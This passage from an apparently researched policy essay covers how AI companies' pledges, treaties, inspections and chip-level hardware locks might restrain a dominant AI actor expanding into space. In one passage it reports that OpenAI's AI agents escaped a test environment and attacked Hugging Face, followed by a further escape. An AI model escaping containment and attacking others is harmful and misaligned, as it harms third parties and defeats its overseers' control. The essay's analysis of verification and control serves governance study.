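This promise is unusually close to what a space rule would require of a leader, since OpenAI agreed to give up a prize that might be within reach. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and the Charter named nobody who could demand that OpenAI keep the promise. The Charter also committed OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It did not define that phrase, which could cover seizing the best asteroids.

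*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI that do not include the promise to stop and assist. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further, which is a much weaker statement than that promise. He also says OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions and will be open about changes to its principles. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project.

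OpenAI's old promise may still have some legal force. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". Ending the agreement would require written consent from both sides. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists use of the Charter's principles among the commitments the department obtained. An attorney general could therefore argue that OpenAI must still honour the clause. A court would then have to decide whether a competitor was value-aligned and likely to succeed, and it might well decline to order a company to help its rival on such vague terms.

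### The change in OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. It capped the first outside investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as a way to share the benefits of AI and remove the incentive "to capture value without bound". No other leading developer has come as close to adopting a Windfall Clause.

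OpenAI removed the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the cap in exchange for about a quarter of the shares. If profits became enormous, it would have received far more under the cap.

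OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the company changed that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted assurance that they would not object to the restructuring. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity".

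Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had less success when he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and unwind the for-profit structure, as Fortune (2026) reported. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, as Michigan Public (2026) noted.

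OpenAI's mission statement proved easy to rewrite. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" by the time of its restructuring. A pledge that depended on the mission statement would have changed with it.

### Safety policies under competition

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* describes the May 2025 version as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, saying that this would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it led the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

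That condition would suit a dominant actor better than the old promise, because a company far ahead can wait without losing its lead. But Anthropic decides whether it is ahead. Its board can change the policy without a vote by customers or the public, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

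Yet OpenAI did pause twice in 2026. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, barred it from developing a model further if the remaining risk was "critical", the level above "high". In 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In July 2026 its AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August. In September, after another escape, it said it was pausing training again, according to a headline alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

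So a leading company can stop valuable work without a court order. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had escaped, and it chose the length of the August pause itself. Keeping a promise to leave the stars alone for decades would require far more restraint.

California also sued, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, but that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. If the case succeeds, it would strengthen the argument that a company's public assurances can have legal consequences even without a contract. A company could still openly withdraw a pledge before breaking it.

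### What makes a pledge harder to drop

A company can quickly replace a statement on its website, but a contract gives a named party the right to object. OpenAI's agreement with California gives that right to a public official. OpenAI needs California's consent to end the agreement, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that the attorneys general of California and Delaware reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI broke the conditions.

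Control over the directors works more directly. The OpenAI Foundation holds special Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation would keep this power even if it sold its entire 26% stake. On safety matters, the directors may consider only the mission, not profit, and a foundation committee can stop a model's release.

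These powers depend on the people who hold them. The foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the restructuring, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to restrain a company they also run.

If a company became too powerful for courts to control, contracts and charitable duties would lose most of their force, because judges rely on others to enforce their orders. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a company with windfall profits might bribe or threaten officials, or win every case. They suggest giving the windfall's distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court. That would keep the lawsuit fair but would not force the company to obey the ruling.

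Trustees might keep their power somewhat longer. They would not need a judge if they could dismiss the chief executive and employees obeyed the replacement. But a chief executive who personally commanded the AI systems might no longer need the employees, so the trustees' power would depend on whom those systems obeyed. A state licence would lose its force even sooner if the company's factories were already in space and needed nothing from Earth.

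A government takeover would break most of these arrangements differently. The state could seize the models and data centres, leaving the trustees in charge of an empty company, and pass a law cancelling the contracts. It would then be both the regulator and the licence holder. Its own treaty obligations would remain, with all their weaknesses.

Assets the company had already handed over would be the most likely to survive. If a foreign foundation owned working factories or launch sites, for example, neither the company nor its government could take them back just by changing a policy. Shares in the company would be much less secure, because a company that ignored its country's courts could also ignore its shareholders.

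### A company with its own rockets

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and the AI business now operates as SpaceXAI. No other leading AI developer has comparable rockets. Musk wrote at the time that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year could add 100 gigawatts of AI computing power in orbit annually. The combined company could therefore make both the AI and the machines that a large space industry would need.

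SpaceX has weaker internal restraints than OpenAI or Anthropic. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024, and no outside foundation or trust chooses SpaceX's directors. In the ratings that Axios reported, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

In the company's 2020 terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet business, customers agreed that Mars is a "free planet" and that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". Settlers would resolve disputes through their own rules. The same terms applied Californian law to service on Earth, in orbit or on the Moon.

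The part about sovereignty fits the non-appropriation rule, but the part about authority conflicts with Article VI, which leaves the United States responsible for the company's activities on Mars. A contract between a company and its customers cannot release a government from a treaty. The clause is weak evidence of what the company would do on Mars, since it was easy to write and may have been partly a joke. It does show that the company has asserted freedom from governments in advance, which is roughly the opposite of a pledge.

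For now, the supervising state is clearly the United States. SpaceX is an American company that launches mainly from American soil, and the Federal Aviation Administration must license those launches and review their payloads. The government could refuse to license a probe's launch today, but refusing would be harder if it relied on the company. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft that took NASA's astronauts to orbit, then withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had no other American vehicle in regular service for those flights. Once the company could build and launch probes from Mars or an asteroid, the government could no longer stop them by refusing a launch licence.

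### Why companies can't simply promise together

A company that fears losing to its rivals will want them to make the same promise, but American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to produce less. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, reducing the value of the subscriptions. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of the other three AI businesses publicly agreed the same day.

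The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior staff at several companies signed in July. It is apparently the one Fortune (2026) described, in which more than 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

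These are allegations, and matching public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. Still, the case shows why lawyers might advise against a joint pledge. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, so a waiver seems unlikely soon.

An agreement to limit asteroid mining would be legally risky for the companies, because it would look like a cartel that keeps supplies low and prices high. A joint promise not to launch interstellar probes would be safer, because nobody sells trips to other stars and no customer would pay more. Companies could also jointly ask Congress to impose the limit by law, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for legislation. Alternatively, companies could make separate promises, but each could then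 drop its own when a rival gets ahead, which was roughly Anthropic's reason for changing its policy.

### A draft space pledge

A minimal pledge could fit on one page. The five clauses below use the stronger features of the existing promises and are meant to avoid their known faults.

An AI developer could pledge that *until 2056, the company will not launch self-replicating probes beyond the Solar System, or knowingly help anyone else do so, unless two-thirds of the UN General Assembly agrees.* The company would give up very little, since on Ord's figures a thirty-year delay loses about ninety galaxies out of billions. The fixed date prevents other countries from blocking settlement forever. The word "knowingly" weakens the pledge, because customers could use a general-purpose AI model to design a probe without telling the company. Without that word, however, the company would be liable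 for work it could not see.

*The company's operations in space will not use more than 200 gigawatts until governments have agreed how to share resources beyond Earth.* This limit is about 1% of the energy humanity uses now, and it applies even if the company reports no profit. If the company's industry doubled every eight months, it would take about four and a half years to grow from the limit to humanity's present energy use, which would give others some time to respond. A limit a hundred times higher would give them almost none. But the expansion Musk described would reach 200 gigawatts in two years, so SpaceXAI would have an immediate reason to refuse the pledge.

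*These limits also bind the company's subsidiaries and successors, and the company will sell or license the relevant technology only to buyers who accept them.* The Windfall Clause has a similar provision for subsidiaries. The buyer requirement addresses the risk that a company sells its technology to someone who never signed. It would not help if a government seized the technology, because it covers only sales and licenses.

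*An independent trust, sharing no directors with the company, must approve every launch beyond Earth orbit, and the company will give it a year's notice.* This pledge avoids the overlap between OpenAI's two boards and gives the trust time to seek a court order. A year may be too short for a full trial. Musk's federal case against OpenAI took about 21 months from filing to verdict, long enough for an industry doubling every eight months to grow sixfold. The trust would therefore need a temporary order while the case continued. Its power to approve launches would matter little once the company had factories in space that could build and launch their own craft.

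*The company may change these terms only with the trust's consent, and a rival's refusal to sign does not release it. If the trust finds that someone else has launched such probes, the limit on the company's own probes ends.* The company could not use Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors until a competitor had launched probes. Waiting for proof would risk few distant galaxies, but the company could lose the nearest stars. Companies could reduce the antitrust risk by signing separately. A company without rockets could accept all five clauses now and give up almost nothing for years, whereas SpaceXAI would have to abandon expansion it has already proposed.

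## Could rivals verify compliance in time to respond?

To hold an actor to a space rule, rivals need verification, a way of checking whether each party is keeping the agreement. They must detect a violation, decide how to respond and carry out the response within the breakout time, the period between a party's first violation and the point at which others can no longer stop it.

### How long is the breakout time?

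Diplomats also use "breakout time" for nuclear programmes, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran's breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year, which gave inspectors time to raise the alarm and governments time to act. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2024 American officials thought Iran would need only a week or two.

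When an advantage comes from growth, the breakout time depends on how large a lead would be decisive and how fast the violator's lead grows. If a lead of A to 1 is decisive, the two sides start level, and the violator's lead doubles in every period D, then

breakout time = D × log₂A

If a tenfold lead were decisive, the violator would need 3.3 doublings. The table also shows how far ahead the violator would be if its rivals took three months to respond.

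| Time for the lead to double | Time to a tenfold lead | Lead after three months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 years | 1.2 times |
| Eight months | 2.2 years | 1.3 times |
| One month | 3.3 months | 8 times |
| One week | 23 days | About 8,000 times |

Nobody knows whether a tenfold lead would be decisive, but the speed of growth affects the breakout time much more than the threshold does. If the violator needed a hundredfold lead instead, the breakout time would only double, whereas a change from yearly to weekly doubling would make it 52 times shorter. A head start would also shorten it. A violator that was already three times ahead would need only 1.7 doublings to reach a tenfold lead, or 12 days at the weekly rate.

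Governments have occasionally acted fast enough to meet even the shortest of these deadlines. American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a blockade eight days later, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. At weekly doubling, a violator would have had a fourfold lead by then. Other responses have been slower. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union called it a space-tracking station and admitted the violation only in 1989. Even at yearly doubling, a violator would have had a 64-fold lead after those six years.

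Much of the delay comes from deciding what the evidence means. If chips are missing from an inventory, someone has to judge whether a clerk made a mistake or a government is hiding a data centre, and the accused government is likely to say it was a mistake. Rivals could save time by agreeing beforehand which signs would trigger which response, but an automatic response to a false alarm could start the conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

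### What would rivals have to watch?

Watching rockets would not be enough, since a decisive advantage might begin in a data centre years before anything left Earth.

| What to observe | Main methods | What they reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use, inspectors | Where most chips are and roughly what they do | Small hidden clusters, and forbidden work that looks like ordinary use |
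| AI research | Publication, audits, interviews, whistleblowers | Methods that companies use openly | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |
| Launches and payloads | Infrared satellites, radar, inspection before launch | When a rocket leaves, where it goes and what it carries | What the owner later does with the payload |
| Industry in space | Telescopes, visits, resident inspectors | The size and energy use of large installations | Small early factories, and what a factory is for |

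AI computing is probably the easiest of these to watch, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario better known as Plan A, describes a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

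If a country hid the other 1.5% of its chips, its secret stock would have to double six times to match its declared one, and inspectors in the chip factories would make it hard to add any. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms could shorten that time without more chips. The essay acknowledges that such deals would become impossible once somebody could train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware.

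Chips are harder to follow once they leave a known building. Nvidia's tracking software can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job their chips run and regularly publish how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. Outside auditors would check the figures. In one example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts this work from 66% of its computing to 20%. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too weak to police a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company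 that reported 20% might be using 26%.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on verified disclosures of how compute is allocated. Without them, a company could move forbidden work to unmonitored computers. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

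Research is harder to monitor than computing because a valuable new method may fit on a few pages. Plan A would have companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while keeping conversations with customers private. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports this as a way to learn which developments are frightening and stop them. But a secret project could read everything its rivals published and keep its own discoveries to itself, so it would have better methods than they did, though fewer chips.

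Large industry in space would be difficult to hide because it gives off heat. At twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, an installation using 200 gigawatts, the limit in the draft space pledge, would radiate about as much heat as a dark asteroid 27 kilometres across. Infrared telescopes have already found asteroids only a few kilometres across at such distances. But the owner could try to direct the heat away from Earth, and a telescope could not show whether the installation was making solar panels or interstellar probes.

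A factory that large might have been growing for years before rivals noticed it. If it started at 20 megawatts and doubled every eight months, it would take almost nine years to reach 200 gigawatts. Rivals would then have more than four years before it matched humanity's present energy use. If it doubled every week instead, they would have only about 46 days after it reached 200 gigawatts.

### Growing in step

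If the breakout time is too short for inspectors, rivals could try to lengthen it by agreeing to balanced growth. They would expand at similar rates, slowly enough that no single violation could give one of them a decisive lead before the others responded. Under Plan A, economies would at most double each year, and governments would enforce this by capping computing power and letting countries trade their shares. If everyone else kept to the cap and one country secretly doubled every six months, its lead would double every year, so it would need 3.3 years to get ten times ahead.

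Equal growth rates matter even if nobody cheats. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the United States growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. They would therefore have to agree on a common pace, and the country that expected to grow faster would have to give up its advantage while it was still unsure of winning.

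The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lengthened breakout times by limiting where each side could put large radars. A nationwide missile defence needs these radars as well as interceptors, and negotiators chose to restrict them because they take years to build and satellites can see them. The Americans found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk years before it could operate, and the Soviet Union eventually dismantled it, but the dispute lasted so long that a technology quicker to build would have been operating before it ended. In space, the equivalents of the radars might be launch sites, chip factories and large solar collectors.

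The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required both sides to cut their forces in step. Each could keep 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. They made the cuts in three stages over seven years so that neither fell far behind the other. They also exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. A side that hid a few dozen warheads would have gained very little against an opponent with thousands. New START later lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

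Self-expanding industry would be much harder to control in this way, because a hidden factory can grow. A country that hides 1% of its warheads still has only that 1% ten years later. But if it hides 1% of its industry in space, and the hidden part doubles every month while the declared part doubles every year, the hidden part will outgrow the declared part in about seven months. Inspectors would have to find much smaller violations than they did under START, and find them sooner.

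These treaties also suggest a limit on how long balanced growth could last. START and New START were each in force for fifteen years. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites these treaties and the Iran agreement as warnings that a deal on AI would probably fall apart if left in place for fifty years, and says the parties should use the time it gives them within a decade or two. A rule against launching probes before 2056 would have to last twice as long as either START treaty did.

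### Three ways to catch and punish a violator

Recent proposals for restraining AI differ in how much cooperation they need, and none of them was designed mainly for space.

| Proposal | What rivals check | How they respond to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Signs of a threatening AI project, mostly through spying | Sabotage, and if necessary attacks on data centres |
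| Draft superintelligence agreement | Chips, large training runs and some research | Economic sanctions and pressure from a coalition led by the United States and China |
| Plan A | Data centres, chip supply and published research | Destruction of computing power built since the deal |

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in 2025. States would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangered their security, and fear of sabotage would keep each of them from racing ahead. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. The approach needs no treaty or inspectors, which is an advantage when governments distrust each other.

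The main difficulty is knowing when to act. The use of a nuclear weapon is obvious, but a state might have to attack a data centre because of what the models inside could become in six months. It may start a war over an ordinary project if it acts too early, or be too late if it waits for certainty. The threat of attack also depends on whether rivals can reach the computers. A country could put its most important ones deep underground or, later, in space, where its rivals might have no weapons that could hit them. The rivals would then have to stop the project during construction.

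*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a much more specific draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have stopped it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

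The limit on chips matters so much because it slows any secret training run. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level of training, but a secret cluster of 1,600, costing about $50 million, would take about a week. Inspectors who waited for signs of such a run would probably arrive after it had finished, so they would need to find the chips before anyone used them.

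Scher and colleagues expect that economic sanctions and the influence of the two great powers would bring other countries into the treaty. This seems plausible for a small country that depends on both powers for trade and chips. The argument applies much less to cheating by one of the two powers, because the other would have lost its main partner in enforcing the treaty.

Plan A comes closest to punishing a great power without a war. Each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each would build its new data centres in countries where the other could destroy them without bombing its rival's soil. American data centres might be in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had added under it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that without this loss, they might resume the race with ten or even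 a hundred times as much computing power as they had when they signed.

This threat is more credible than a threat of general war, because carrying it out would return the two sides roughly to where they started and kill few or no people. But it would not undo everything. A violator might have copied its best models to a hidden site, and destroying data centres in Mongolia would not affect factories on an asteroid. To cover space, the parties would also have to make each side able to disable the other's new industry there, for instance by shutting down its power stations. They would have to arrange this while the factories were still small, since nobody could force a dominant actor to accept it later.

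### Would governments agree to any of this?

According to 80,000 Hours, the Plan A team puts the chance that governments adopt the plan or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. These figures imply only about a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a deal and avoids catastrophe under it. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

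A commenter on the announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks the scenario depends on unstated political assumptions. American leaders would want the deal it describes only if they believed in a race to superintelligence and saw it as inseparable from their relations with China. The commenter doubts that politicians think in these terms. If voters became frightened and angry enough, candidates might find it easier to promise a government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover could remove the companies' resistance to a deal, but it would also give one government direct control of the technology that might make it dominant.

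The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten adds that governments change course in a crisis and tend to adopt whatever plan is already available. That is a good reason to write detailed plans in advance, but it doesn't make the two governments more likely to trust each other.

China might well agree, since it is behind and an enforced tie would be better for it than losing. An agreement is less attractive to the United States, which would give up its lead, though that lead may be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. If he is right,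 the United States could start before the two countries trust each other.

In September 2026, concerns about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A limit on interstellar probes would restrict the United States and China far less than an AI slowdown, because neither country plans to launch any soon. But without a slowdown, each would have to rely on its rival still being able to enforce the limit after an intelligence explosion.

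### Why probe launches are a hard case

Rivals would usually have to stop a probe before it left for another star, because its makers may be unable to recall it and could build it to ignore new instructions.

A launch from Earth is easy to detect. Infrared satellites can pick up a rocket's exhaust within about a minute, and radar can track the rocket into orbit. But neither can show what the rocket is carrying. A self-replicating probe might weigh as little as a kilogram, so it could travel as a small part of a much larger satellite and leave Earth orbit months later.

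Space traffic is also growing quickly. SCSP's *AI+ Space* says tracked objects in space rose from about 25,000 in 2019 to 48,500 a few years later. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* counts about 15,000 working and defunct satellites, with 100,000 projected by 2030. Reaching 100,000 would take roughly fifty new satellites a day, and any of them could carry a hidden probe.

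Rivals may be able to detect preparations to launch a fast probe because it needs so much energy. Even with perfect efficiency, accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about eight hours. Anyone doing this would need huge lasers or solar collectors, which rivals could look for. At 10% of the speed of light, the same probe would need only as much energy as a large power station produces in five days, so inspectors would have a much harder time noticing the preparations.

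Slow probes give rivals more time to respond. At 10% of the speed of light, a probe would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A rival probe traveling at 12% would arrive first if it launched within seven years of the first. But an actor with a decisive advantage might prevent rivals from launching any probes. And if rivals could respond only by launching their own, their response would also end the restraint rule.

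Inspection before launch would avoid this choice. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate that would check payloads at launch sites to keep weapons out of space, but the United States opposed it. A few years later, American monitors guarded American satellites at Chinese launch sites against technology theft. They were there to protect secrets, whereas inspectors would need to uncover them, but they show that a rival's officials can work at a launch site without stopping its operations.

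Inspectors could weigh a payload, scan it for hidden compartments, check how much propellant it carried and seal it until launch. These inspections would take time and expose commercial and military secrets. If SpaceX launched the million tonnes of satellites a year that Elon Musk has described, at 150 tonnes a flight, inspectors would have to clear about 18 flights a day. They could instead inspect a random sample of payloads, but someone hiding a single one-kilogram probe would probably get it through. Sampling would be more likely to catch a violator that needed to send thousands of probes.

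A complete scan would still not reveal whether a mining factory would be used to build self-replicating probes. Both a probe and a legitimate asteroid mine need machines that dig, refine metal and make parts, so the owner could launch an ordinary mining factory and later send it instructions to build probes. Once the factory was working, the next launches would start from the asteroid, far from any inspector on Earth. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty allows visits, but these would be little help because a visitor from Earth might take months to arrive. Inspectors, or monitoring equipment that the owner could not disable, would have to travel with the first self-expanding machines.

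Rivals might go further and control launch sites jointly, so that no rocket could leave without every party's consent. The Baikonur launch site shows how a weaker country can restrain a stronger one. Russia rents Baikonur from Kazakhstan, which suspended launches of Russia's Proton rocket after crashes in 1999 and 2007. Kazakhstan could not have forced Russia to stop all rocket launches, but it could close a site that Russia needed. Russia has since built a launch site on its own territory, Vostochny, partly to depend less on Kazakhstan.

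A dominant actor could do the same unless the agreement covered every launch site and the factories that supply them. It would need very little time if its AI systems could design and build a new site in weeks. Joint control would work best before AI systems can build that quickly, mainly by delaying a violator. The violator would have to build something large and visible before it could launch, which would give its rivals time to act.

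### Would it help to build advanced AI together?

The United States and China could remove part of the problem by building their most capable AI in one shared project, so that neither gets it before the other. They would still have to check that nobody was running a second project in secret, so they would need most of the same inspections of chips and data centres.

A shared project would equalise the two countries' software more than their economies. Either partner could copy the models and leave, and the one with more chips, factories and rockets would then get more from them. In the example of unequal growth, the American economy became nine times as large as China's even without better AI. The partners would therefore also need balanced growth in hardware and industry. The location of the data centres would matter too, because a government could seize those on its own territory.

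Scher and colleagues prefer to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They argue that nobody yet knows how to align such a system with human values, whether in a national or an international project. Sharing a dangerous system would prevent one country from using it against the other but would not keep it under control.

Countries outside the project might be no safer, since the partners would together hold the decisive advantage each had feared in the other and could divide the Solar System between them. Partly for this reason, Plan A avoids a single project and would let companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI, so that more than one government could still respond to a breach. More companies would also mean more data centres and laboratories to inspect.

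Partners in space might bind themselves more firmly by making their equipment useless without each other's. On the International Space Station, Russian modules provide much of the propulsion while American solar panels supply most of the electricity, and the two countries kept working together there after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An asteroid base could work the same way, with one partner supplying the computers and the other the fuel. Neither could then expand alone until it had learned to make what the other supplied, but very capable AI might cut the time this takes from years to weeks.

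## Can hardware locks hold an actor that builds its own hardware?

Partners on an asteroid base could stop each other from expanding alone by withholding parts. A hardware lock is a mechanism built into chips or other equipment that permits only agreed uses. It would let partners stop each other by withholding the digital signature that authorizes use. Locked chips would stop working when their permission ran out, even if the government using them ignored a treaty it had signed. But a state far ahead in AI could presumably make chips without locks.

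### How a chip could enforce an agreement

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would handle everything that enters or leaves the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out how the licence check might go. Put together, the two designs would work roughly like this:

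1. The lock generates a random number that it has never used before, and the chip's owner sends the number to whoever grants permission.
2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The lock checks the signature against a public key stored on the chip. A valid licence tops up a usage allowance, which falls with every operation and stops the chip when it reaches zero.
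4. While the chip works, the guarantee processor compares the job with the agreed rules, such as a ceiling on the computing that may go into one model, and blocks anything that exceeds them.
5. The guarantee processor signs a report for the other parties. The report might confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about it.
6. If someone opens the enclosure, a sensor triggers the erasure of the chip's secret keys, so it can no longer sign reports. The same sensor could blow thousands of tiny fuses and ruin the chip.

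The lock depends on regular permission because an "off" signal might not reach a chip that its owner had hidden or shielded. The fresh number in the first step prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small locks across a chip, each controlling some simple but essential operation. Ten thousand of them would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once.

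### What exists in late 2026

Some of the parts needed for hardware locks are already on the market. Many AI chips can encrypt their data and prove certain facts about themselves to another computer. The H100 also counts its own operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers these counters weak against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

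Ansari rated twenty mechanisms by how close they were to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant metering and enforcement inside the chip, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the technology would take another four years to spread widely enough.

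Older chips would remain in use throughout that time, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would still provide half of the total after one year and a sixteenth after four. An agreement to slow down would therefore keep unlocked chips important for longer.

American legislation has so far focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, meant to stop chip smuggling to China, passed a House committee by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, predicted that it would be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. Senators were still considering adding it in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately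 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them.

According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would require location checks within 180 days and a study of tamper prevention and workload verification within a year. The government could then make chipmakers add further mechanisms over the following two years. So even if the bill passes, chips that enforce limits on their own use won't arrive soon.

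### Who holds the keys?

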